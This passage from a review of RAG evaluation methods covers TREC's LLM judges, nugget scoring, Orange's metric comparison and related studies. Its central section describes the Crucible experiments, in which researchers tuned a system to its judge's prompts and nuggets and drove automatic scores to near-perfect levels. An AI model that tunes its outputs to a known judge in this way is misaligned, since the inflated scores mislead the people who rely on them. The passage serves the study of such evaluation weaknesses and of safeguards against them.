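| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 0.635 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 0.574 | 0.627 |

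The two judges that were also part of the system gave it the higher scores at first. When another OpenAI model re-ranked the results, the score from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose the most and the score from Qwen fell. Both changes would fit judges favouring rankings made by themselves or by related models. The evidence is only suggestive, since it covers only 22 requests and Ministral's generous grading may explain part of its higher score.

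People still assessed some of the written answers in 2026. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors compared answers side by side for 17 requests, then for 25 more with a list of key facts as a guide. Of the team's two systems in these comparisons, the assessors preferred one in the first batch and the other in the second. The system they preferred in the first batch had covered fewer key facts by the automatic count. Human preferences thus also depend on the instructions, which makes it harder to treat them as a single standard.

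TREC now has a separate track for testing LLM judges. The proposal, *TREC Auto Judge*, argues that each track had picked its own LLM judge with little evidence that it was the best choice. In the 2026 edition, teams received the runs from other tracks and had until October 14 to submit a predicted score for each system. The organizers planned to compare the resulting leaderboards with those from human assessments and to look for the weaknesses of each type of judge.

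## The CRUCIBLE experiments: near-perfect scores from knowledge of the test

The Waterloo team used an LLM judge to rank passages, and a developer can tune written reports to a judge in much the same way. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called Crucible and gave it increasing knowledge of its judge: first the general approach, then the prompts, then the list of facts the judge checked for. With all three, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. Human assessors later also found an improvement from the prompts, but it was smaller than the gain in the judge's scores.

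### Nuggets and the AutoARGUE judge

A long report has no single right answer, so evaluators often check it against a list of nuggets, which are facts that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos et al., 2025) traces the method to TREC's 2003 question-answering track. An assessor lists the nuggets, decides which are vital, and then marks which ones appear in each system's answer. For a query about African rulers and the triangular trade, one vital nugget was that the rulers sold slaves to European traders.

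*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed ARGUE, a framework for evaluating reports that cite their sources. Its nuggets are questions with acceptable answers. AutoARGUE is an open-source version that uses an LLM to do the matching, which was Llama 3.3 70B in the Crucible experiments.

Suppose the haulier asks for a short report on Alder Bridge. An assessor writes five nuggets covering the reopening date, the repair work, the weight limit, the contractor and the footpath. The system returns four sentences with one citation each.

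| Sentence | Nuggets covered | Does the cited document support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge reopened to lorries in May 2021, after the council had replaced the deck | 2 | Yes |
| The bridge has a weight limit of 40 tonnes | 1 | Yes |
| The repairs cost £2 million | 0 | No |
| The ferry timetable changes in June | 0 | Yes |

*Insider Knowledge* uses four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Score here |
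|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | Covered nuggets / all nuggets on the list | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Nugget density | Covered nuggets / sentences | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Relevant sentences | Sentences that cover a nugget / all sentences | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Citation support | Supported citations / all citations | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Citation support resembles claim-level faithfulness, except that the judge grades whole sentences, each against only the document it cites. Deleting the last two sentences would raise density to 1.5 and the scores for relevant sentences and citation support to 1. Recall, the only one of these metrics that rewards a system for adding anything, would stay at 0.60.

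### What Crucible knew and what it gained

Crucible works backwards from an evaluation of this kind:

1. An LLM reads the retrieved documents and drafts its own nuggets, in the question-and-answer form that ARGUE uses.
2. For each nugget, it looks for a passage with the answer and turns the passage into one self-contained sentence.
3. The program assembles the sentences with the highest confidence into a report and cites the document behind each one.

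Dietz and colleagues tested it on 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, which has ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi with machine translations into English. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets per request after reading the documents, without an LLM's help. The researchers wanted human nuggets because a system can easily reproduce those written by a similar LLM, which would have made the comparison less clear.

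Crucible's output still overlapped with the assessors' nuggets in places. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible generated the question "How many RoundUp cases has Bayer lost so far?" Its answer sentence also covered an assessor's question about what the lawsuits allege. Crucible also generated one assessor's nugget without seeing it, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

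The researchers then added knowledge of the test in stages. The percentages below are relative, so a 20% rise raises a score from 0.75 to 0.90.

| What Crucible shared with the test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The general approach | Compared Crucible with GINGER, a nugget-based system designed for a different evaluation | Crucible about 16 to 100% higher, depending on the measure |
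| The judge's citation prompt | Dropped citations that the prompt rejected | Citation support up 18 to 20% |
| The judge's nugget prompt | Dropped sentences that did not cover Crucible's own nuggets | Density up 11 to 140%, relevant sentences up 3 to 7%, recall usually down |
| The assessors' nuggets | Used them in place of Crucible's own | Nugget recall up 44 to 59% |
| Nuggets and prompts together | Combined the changes | 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures |

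The first row is the weakest evidence, because GINGER and Crucible differ in much more than their knowledge of the test. A companion paper, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), also reports that Crucible beats GINGER on the same collection, but presents this as evidence that Crucible is the better system. Crucible's lead could come partly from being a better system and partly from knowing the test.

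The rows on prompts are cleaner because each compares Crucible with itself. But a bug left out part of Crucible's own prompts, so the unfiltered system may have been worse than intended, which would have given the filters more to remove. The researchers put updated results in an online appendix.

The experiment's design almost guarantees the near-perfect scores in the last row. Crucible generates a sentence for each of the assessor's questions and keeps it only if Llama accepts it under AutoARGUE's prompts. AutoARGUE then scores the same sentences by prompting the same model with nearly the same questions. Llama's answers can vary between runs, which may be why the scores are not exactly 1. The UMBRELA re-ranking was circular in the same way.

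Leaked nuggets and leaked prompts distort a score differently. A system with the nuggets may give answers that are correct and useful to a reader who wants exactly those facts, but its score doesn't show how well it would handle other requests. A system with the prompts keeps whatever the judge accepts, including content the judge accepts by mistake.

Suppose Crucible has 100 candidate sentences, of which 60 have real support. The judge accepts 55 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 40.

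| | Sentences | Judge's score | True share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After filtering with the same judge | 70 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

In this example the filter is worth using because it raises true support by 19 points. But the judge's scores show a gain of 30 points and no remaining errors.

### Whether people saw the gains

Dietz and colleagues write that they do not believe their near-perfect results represent real achievements. Their direct evidence can't settle the matter either way, because the people who built the system compared only one pair of reports. They picked two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from basic Crucible and one made with both the prompts and the assessors' nuggets, and could not agree on which had more relevant facts. The basic report gave a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements. The other identified companies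 such as Bayer more clearly, and one member of the team considered its citations more faithful, which is why the team recommends the citation filter to other developers.

The team also entered versions of Crucible in four TREC 2025 tracks and compared citation scores from two of them, RAGTIME and RAG. *Insider Knowledge* reports that in RAGTIME, where AutoARGUE was the judge, the citation filter raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and that all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, NIST's assessors checked citations by hand, and three versions scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The researchers conclude that people could see differences AutoARGUE missed, and that the attack had exposed a weakness in it.

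This comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the tracks had different documents and requests and graded citations differently. The RAG track's measure, weighted precision, gives a citation 1 point for full support and half a point for partial support, then divides the total by the number of citations. Two full, one partial and one unsupported citation would score 2.5/4, or about 0.63. AutoARGUE's check gives no half points.

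The human scores also do not compare reports with and without the citation filter. Dietz, Li and colleagues regret in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* that the assessors judged none of their unfiltered runs in the RAG track. The highest of the three scores came from a version that extracted sentences using only the nugget's question, without the expected answer. The team suspects that supplying the answer led the LLM to write sentences that the passage did not fully support.

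RAGTIME's own assessors later supplied the missing human citation scores. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* gives them alongside automatic scores for the same short reports of up to 2,000 characters.

| Crucible run | Filters | AutoARGUE | Human assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ansR-bareconf | None | 0.827 | 0.487 |
| ansR-conf | Citation | 0.946 | 0.541 |
| ansR | Citation and nugget | 0.940 | 0.549 |
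| ablR (questions only) | Citation and nugget | 0.961 | 0.559 |

(The automatic scores differ from the 0.83 and 0.99 in *Insider Knowledge*, and the team's competition paper has a third set, with 0.778 for the unfiltered run. The earlier papers probably used preliminary results.)

The first two rows come close to a controlled test. According to TREC's 2025 description, ansR-conf checks citation support and otherwise relies on the system's confidence in each sentence. The unfiltered run relies on that confidence alone. The filter produced a gain of 0.119 when AutoARGUE did the scoring and 0.054 when people did, a little under half as much. Unsupported sentences fell from 17% to 5% by AutoARGUE's count and from 51% to 46% by the human count.

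So the filter probably helped, though the overview gives no significance test for this pair. The human column also includes labels from GPT-5 Mini, which the organizers used to fill in 7,961 of the 25,032 citation labels after an error in assigning the work left them missing. The model's precision and recall were both about 0.81 on 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, and it is at least a different model from the one in Crucible's filter.

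The other rows weaken the argument in *Insider Knowledge*. The three filtered versions in the table have the same names as those that scored 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80 in the RAG track. In RAGTIME, human assessors' scores for the three were within 0.018 of one another, and AutoARGUE's were within 0.021. Much of the wide spread in the RAG track must therefore come from that track's documents, requests and grading, so the spread is not good evidence that AutoARGUE missed something.

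The full set of eight filtered Crucible runs that have both scores provides better evidence. AutoARGUE's scores ranged from 0.920 to 0.961 and the human scores from 0.524 to 0.643. The two sets of scores agreed on the order of 12 pairs of runs and disagreed on 15, with one tie. Across all the runs in the comparison, Kendall's tau for this measure was 0.66, so AutoARGUE ranked systems fairly well in general but did not help to choose among those that had already passed its own check. Some of the disagreement may be because similar runs are hard for any judge to rank.

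Of the eight runs, the one that people rated highest ranked seventh under AutoARGUE. It also had the highest human score for citation support of any run in the track. Borrowing the judge's prompt inflated Crucible's scores, but Crucible's citations were still well supported, and the borrowed prompt may have helped with that.

People also scored other teams' systems much lower than AutoARGUE did. The run auto_swarm_mt scored 0.929 with AutoARGUE and 0.511 with people, a slightly larger gap than ansR-conf's. Unless that team also borrowed the prompt, a large gap between AutoARGUE's scores and people's is not by itself a sign of circularity.

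### Nuggets from the same model

A system can also benefit from sharing a model with its evaluator, even without a leak. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of nuggets for evaluation. An LLM drafts the nuggets from retrieved documents, other steps merge paraphrases and remove bad answers, and a classifier picks the best 20 per request using 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the requester's goal. AutoARGUE then scores reports against these nuggets.

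The researchers applied this to 59 RAGTIME runs, once with nuggets from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and once with nuggets from Llama. They compared the rankings by nugget recall with two others that used the assessors' nuggets, one with matching by AutoARGUE and one with matching by people.

| Model that drafted the nuggets | Tau with AutoARGUE on the assessors' nuggets | Tau with the fully human ranking |
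|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.734 | 0.505 |
| Llama | 0.319 | 0.505 |

Ten of the runs were versions of Crucible, which used Llama. When DoGMaTiQ also used Llama to draft the evaluation's nuggets, these ten runs received inflated scores and formed a cluster apart from the rest. This is expected because Crucible drafts its own nuggets in nearly the same steps as DoGMaTiQ, so the evaluation used questions similar to those Crucible generates. The cluster did not appear when Claude drafted the evaluation's nuggets, although the steps were the same.

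Li and colleagues did not run Crucible with Claude to see whether the advantage moved to the other set of nuggets, though they expect that it would. Llama's nuggets were also less tailored to the person making the request, which could lower tau without any circularity. And the last column shows no difference between the models. (A version of tau that gives more weight to the top ranks did favour Claude, by 0.383 to 0.287.)

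When the researchers kept only the top-priority run from each team, which left 12 runs, including one from Crucible, tau rose from 0.319 to 0.485 for Llama's nuggets but barely changed for Claude's. The inflated scores of ten similar Crucible runs probably caused much of the lower correlation for Llama's nuggets.

### Safeguards

RAGTIME happened to test the effect of keeping nuggets secret. Entrants could not see the nuggets, but anyone could download AutoARGUE's prompts, and Crucible's filters called two functions from its code. According to the competition paper, most of Crucible's filtered runs had citation support of about 0.9, compared with a median of 0.77 for all entrants, but their nugget coverage was 0.27 to 0.35, around the median of 0.33. Crucible therefore gained a clear advantage only where the evaluation material was public. The experiment with perfectly guessed nuggets describes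 a worst case that real systems did not come near in 2025.

The nuggets rarely stay secret, however, because organizers usually publish them afterwards so that others can reuse the test. Crucible chose its nuggets with a classifier trained on assessors' nuggets from 2024. In RAGTIME, coverage was about 0.33 with this classifier, compared with 0.27 when the system chose the most frequent nuggets. Studying past tests to learn what readers want is legitimate, but it also makes future nuggets easier to guess.

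Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing test collections through platforms for blind evaluation such as TIRA, so that researchers can run experiments without seeing the answers. TREC's track for testing LLM judges uses TIRA and includes outputs from the Crucible attacks, so new judges will be tested on them. Blind evaluation protects nuggets and any new prompts, but it can't protect the AutoARGUE prompts that are already public. Hiding prompts also prevents outside researchers from inspecting a judge for faults.

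Using a judge from another model family is easier. In the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B grade the same citations that the assessors graded. Their figures for the three filtered Crucible runs are below.

| Crucible run | Human assessors | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| ablR | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ansR | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ansR-conf | 0.59 | 0.75 |

GPT-OSS ranked the three runs in the same order as people did, even though all three had passed a filter that used Llama. It scored all three too high, especially the worst one. Three runs on 17 requests are limited evidence, but DoGMaTiQ's change from Llama to Claude also suggests that changing the judge offers some protection. That protection lasts only until a developer filters with the new judge too, which any developer could do with GPT-OSS because anyone can download it.

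The safeguard that takes the most work is to have people write the nuggets. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that the person should go first, because people who review an LLM's suggestions tend to approve them, and the nuggets then remain largely the LLM's. In Dietz's prototype, an expert first highlights text or takes notes on anonymous system outputs. An LLM then rephrases each note as a question, shows which outputs would match it, and does most of the matching. Dietz describes the tool but does not test whether it makes scores harder to inflate.

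Pradeep and colleagues found that, at TREC 2024, starting from an LLM's draft nuggets did not noticeably bring human and LLM matching closer together. This is mildly reassuring about anchoring, but matching tests whether an answer contains a nugget, not whether a system could have predicted the nugget.

Nuggets written by people can still inflate scores if they leak. People wrote every nugget for the 19 requests in *Insider Knowledge*, and Crucible still scored almost perfectly once it had them. Human-written nuggets also don't protect the citation check, which uses no nuggets. To protect that check, a developer can keep the filter and have people label a sample of the sentences that pass it. In the example with 100 candidate sentences, someone who read the 70 that passed would find 15 that lacked support even though the judge had approved them.

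## Orange's comparison of four metric libraries with human ratings

Developers choosing among these scores need to know which ones agree with people on their own documents. The French telecom company Orange tested this on a system it was building. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared scores from four libraries with human ratings of the system's answers. Several scores that used a reference answer agreed well with the raters, while faithfulness scores agreed only weakly. Brabant warns that even a strong correlation may partly reflect how easy the questions were.

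### The questions and the ratings

The system answers questions in French from 479 business documents on topics such as Orange's commercial offers and customer relations. Its search combines embeddings with the word-matching formula BM25 and passes the top five passages to GPT-3.5. Employees wrote 96 questions with reference answers and marked the words in the documents that contained each answer. The documents had no answer to 15 of the questions, so the right response to those was to abstain.

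Two employees then rated every answer from 1 to 5. One of them had also helped write the questions. The examples below apply their rubric to the haulier's question about when Alder Bridge reopened to lorries.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail | It reopened to lorries in May 2021 |
| 4 | Factual, but lacks useful information or adds too much that is unimportant | The date, then a history of the footpath |
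| 3 | Partly correct with small errors, or "I don't know" when the reference answer has the information | I don't know |
| 2 | Factually incorrect | It reopened to lorries in May 2019 |
| 1 | Off topic | The ferry timetable changes in June |

The two sets of ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Brabant treats 0.85 as an estimate of the highest correlation with human ratings that an automatic score could achieve. The true limit is probably nearer 0.96, because Brabant compared the automatic scores with the average of the two ratings, which is more reliable than either rating alone.

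### Which scores agreed with the raters

The French original, Brabant's *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, charts 20 scores for answers and 11 for retrieval. They come from the libraries Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik, and from a few older measures. RAGChecker's judge splits texts into claims and checks whether another text supports them. Brabant gives only a few of the correlations as numbers and describes the others in words.

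| Score | What it compares | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker precision, recall and F1 | Claims in the answer and in the reference answer | Very strong, especially for recall |
| METEOR | Words in the answer and in the reference answer | Surprisingly good |
| RAGChecker claim recall | Claims in the reference answer and the retrieved passages | About 0.7 |
| Word-level recall | The marked words and the retrieved passages | 0.35 |
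| Faithfulness and hallucination scores | The answer and the retrieved passages | Weak |
| Document-level recall | The marked documents and the retrieved documents | 0.05 |
| Opik moderation | None (it checks the answer for harmful content) | None |

Brabant expected the weak result for faithfulness, since those scores do not use the reference answer. The rubric also covers correctness, which faithfulness leaves out. The result shows that these scores are a poor substitute for a rating of overall quality, but not that they measure faithfulness badly.

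METEOR, designed for machine translation in the 2000s, matches synonyms and word stems as well as exact words. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews such measures and concludes that word overlap suits short factual texts. Many of Orange's questions ask who, when or how many, and these are hard to answer well without reusing the words of the reference.

The two kinds of retrieval recall differ because document-level recall counts a search as successful if any retrieved passage comes from the right document, while word-level recall is the share of the marked words that the retrieved passages contain. Suppose the reopening date of Alder Bridge is on page 7 of a long report, and the search returns only page 2, about the footpath. Document-level recall is 1, though the model can't give the date, and word-level recall is 0.

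Both correlations are imprecise because there were only 96 questions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.51 for word-level recall and −0.15 to 0.25 for document-level recall. Brabant chose word-level recall as the standard for judging other retrieval scores partly because it had the highest correlation of the measures considered, so its correlation of 0.35 may be slightly too high.

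Against that standard, DeepEval's contextual precision did fairly well, with a correlation above 0.5, although it doesn't use the marked words. The Ragas scores that don't use an LLM did very poorly. They count the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, and a marked answer of two words is many edits away from a 200-word passage even if the passage contains it.

These results may not carry over to other scores with similar names. In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) applied 20 evaluation frameworks to the same 200 examples and attributed 99.8% of the variation in scores to differences between frameworks rather than sampling noise. Some of this variation is expected, since the frameworks aren't all designed to measure the same thing.

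### A score that measures only the question

RAGChecker's claim recall measures search quality without using the system's answer, yet it correlated with ratings of that answer at about 0.7, twice as strongly as word-level recall. Brabant doubts that search quality can explain such a high correlation and suggests that the score also captures how easy a question is.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Word-level recall identifies words by their position in the documents. If an employee marked the date in the council's notice and the search found the same date in a newsletter, word-level recall would be 0 and claim recall would be 1, and the haulier would still get the right answer. Claim recall may therefore be the better measure of the search. But the Orange data can't separate this explanation from Brabant's, because all the answers came from one system.

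Brabant illustrates the problem with an imaginary score that measures only how easy a question is, regardless of the answer. In the invented figures below, two systems answer the same four questions.

| Question | Ease score, both systems | Human rating, system A | Human rating, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the weight limit on Alder Bridge? | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| When did it reopen to lorries? | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
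| Who replaced the deck? | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Can a heavier lorry cross with a permit? | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 3.75 | 2.75 |

The ease score gives both system A and system B 0.60, although people rate A a full point higher. It would give 0.60 to any other system too, whatever its answers. Yet it correlates with the human ratings at 0.92 for system A and 0.95 for system B, better than the two raters at Orange agreed with each other, so a developer who tested it on only one of the systems would think it excellent.

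Adding a second system doesn't help if the developer pools all the answers. The correlation over all eight answers in the table is still 0.86, because most of the variation in the ratings comes from the questions.

For example, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a "sentinel" score to predict a translation's quality from the original sentence alone. It can learn, for instance, that translators make more mistakes in sentences with many names. On Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 competition, the sentinel ranked 4th when they pooled all the translations, ahead of a GPT-4 judge in 7th place. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, the sentinel fell to last place and the GPT-4 judge rose to joint first.

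*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports the same pattern for English-to-German translations from 2024. A sentinel of this kind had a higher pooled correlation with human scores (0.262) than BLEU did (0.149), but its correlation within each sentence was 0.

The danger may be smaller for a general LLM judge. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 judge had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts because it had not been trained on human ratings of translations. Most RAG judges have not been trained on human ratings either. Claim recall is more at risk, since a question with a short, plainly worded answer probably makes both the search and the writing easier.

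### Three ways to validate a score

Brabant's review of earlier work describes three ways to check a score against human ratings. They differ in what people rate and which faults the check can reveal.

| Method | What people supply | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on one system | A rating of each answer | A score unrelated to the ratings | Whether the score depends on the answer or the question |
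| Preference between paired answers | The better of two answers to each question | A score that depends only on the question | Whether a value such as 0.75 is good |
| Correlation across systems | Ratings of several systems on the same questions | A score that depends only on the question, unless the developer pools all the answers | Whether the result holds for other systems |

The Orange study used the one-system method. Brabant argues that this method can still rule out candidate metrics, since a score that correlates poorly with the human ratings does not measure what the raters measured. This seems right for Opik's moderation score, but it is less certain for scores with a weak positive correlation because the confidence intervals are wide.

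WikiEval, the first test of Ragas, used paired answers. The ease score would fail such a test because it ties on every pair. WikiEval and Orange each had two human raters, who agreed well with each other. Oliva and colleagues object that WikiEval had only two, but the number of questions and the kinds of errors in the answers matter more than the number of raters.

A developer with several systems can average each system's metric scores and compare these with the averages of people's ratings, as TREC's researchers did with their leaderboards. This requires a fair number of systems, because with only two the developer can learn only whether the metric puts them in the right order. The developer can also calculate a correlation across systems for each question and then average the correlations. Brabant cites two studies in which this second method better distinguished good metrics from bad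 ones.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a variant that also works with two systems. For each question, it takes the difference between the two answers' human ratings and the difference between their metric scores, then correlates these differences over all questions. In the table of bridge questions, the human differences between A and B are 1, 0, 2 and 1, while the ease score's differences are all 0, so the correlation counts as 0. Unlike a simple preference, the method keeps the size of each difference, but one extreme rating can distort the correlation.

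None of these methods rules out a score that relies on superficial features of the answers. Another sentinel was given only the translation, without the original sentence, so it could assess the German's fluency but not its accuracy. Even among translations of the same sentence, its correlation with human scores was 0.298, compared with 0.196 for BLEU. A RAG judge that scores fluent answers higher could pass a paired test in the same way. A developer could catch this by including pairs of equally fluent answers that differ only in a date or a "not".

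Brabant recommends using at least two RAG systems that resemble those the developer will later compare. To add a second system, Orange would have had to rate another 96 answers. Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* provides the raw scores and analysis code, so outsiders can recalculate the correlations, but they can't easily test another system because the company has not released the questions.

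### Close averages in the ragR test

*ragR* describes an R package with its own version of the Ragas scores and tests them against the judgments of two annotators. The test used three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The system answered 30 questions about each document, with GPT-4o mini as both the writer and the judge. The annotators checked the same passages and statements as the judge.

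Across four scores and three documents, ten of the twelve averages were within 0.09 of the human average. *ragR* presents this as evidence that the judge closely reproduces human judgments.

However, the human ratings were mostly high, so a metric could come close to them by giving everything a high score. Every question was answerable from its document, and the annotators rated every answer about the textbook and the policy brief fully relevant. They also judged over 90% of the statements in the answers to be supported. The table therefore compares the judge with a constant score of 1. It shows the average distance of each from the human score per question, which for the constant score is 1 minus the human average.

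| Score | Anatomy: judge | Anatomy: always 1 | Policy: judge | Policy: always 1 | Alice: judge | Alice: always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.216 |
| Context recall | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.183 | 0.017 |
| Faithfulness | 0.155 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.094 |
| Answer relevance | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.125 | 0.042 |

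The constant score was closer than the judge to the human ratings in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all six for faithfulness and answer relevance. Close averages are therefore weak evidence that a judge works when nearly everything it scores is good. The judge may still be useful, since a constant score could never detect a bad answer.

The judge's results on unsupported statements are more informative. The judge and the annotators mostly rejected different statements, and their Cohen's kappa on faithfulness was 0.26 for the textbook, −0.01 for the policy brief and 0.30 for *Alice*. The package's developers point out that kappa tends to be low when almost all labels are the same, and they prefer another measure, on which agreement was about 0.9. But the two annotators' labels were also almost all the same, and their kappa with each other was 0.60 to 0.75.

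The best evidence for the judge is its agreement with the annotators on context precision, where kappa was 0.59 to 0.72. The annotators found many passages useful and many useless, so agreement by chance was less likely.

### Whether better retrieval brings better answers

Developers often use a retrieval score to predict answer quality. The correlation of 0.35 at Orange suggests a modest link, but it comes from comparing different questions. A more direct test is to change the search and keep the questions the same.

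Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, used a collection of 947 laws and other policy documents on AI. They trained three versions of the search model ColBERTv2 on examples from the collection and measured their results on 50 queries. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. If that passage comes first for one query and fourth for another, MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. They then compared answers to 300 other questions, using Ragas-style scores for relevance and for accuracy against a reference answer.

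| | Original search | Search trained on policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| MRR | 0.642 | 0.726 to 0.748 |
| Recall in the top 5 passages | 0.220 | 0.268 to 0.301 |
| Recall in the top 20 passages | 0.585 | 0.484 to 0.506 |
| Answer accuracy, original Mistral 7B | 0.605 | 0.580 |
| Answer accuracy, Mistral 7B tuned on human preferences | 0.601 | 0.559 |

MRR rose by 0.08 to 0.11, while answer accuracy fell slightly with both writing models. Mathur and colleagues conclude that improving one component does not necessarily improve the answers.

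The table suggests a more specific explanation. The system passed the top 20 passages to the writing model, so recall at that depth was the measure that best matched its design, and it fell by 0.08 to 0.10. The trained search was better at putting one relevant passage near the top, but its top 20 included fewer of the relevant passages.

That explanation is uncertain too. People had labelled only passages from the original search's top 50, so the trained versions got no credit for any new passages they found. The drop in accuracy with the original Mistral is also small enough to be noise.

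Some of the 300 questions concerned policies missing from the collection. For these, the search returned related but outdated documents or similar laws from another country, and the model sometimes based its answer on them. The researchers say stronger retrieval sometimes made these wrong answers sound more confident, but give only examples, without a count. A faithfulness score would not catch these errors if the answer repeated the wrong document accurately. The tuned Mistral scored slightly higher on faithfulness than the original, 0.80 to 0.78, in a separate test with other questions, but was no more accurate with either search.

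There is also evidence that a suitable retrieval score can predict answer quality. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues combined 15 search methods with four ways of writing reports, using the same requests and language model throughout. They measured how many of the required nuggets appeared in the retrieved documents and how many appeared in the finished report. The two were strongly correlated, even when comparing system averages, where differences in difficulty between requests cannot explain the result.

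Part of this link comes from using the same nuggets for both measurements, and the study didn't test whether the reports were faithful. But its retrieval scores reward finding all the needed facts, whereas MRR considers only the first relevant passage. This difference may also explain why word-level recall did better than document-level recall in Orange's comparison.

The link was weaker for systems that search repeatedly. A system that detects a gap in its evidence can search again with a new query, so its final report depends less on how well the search handled the original request.
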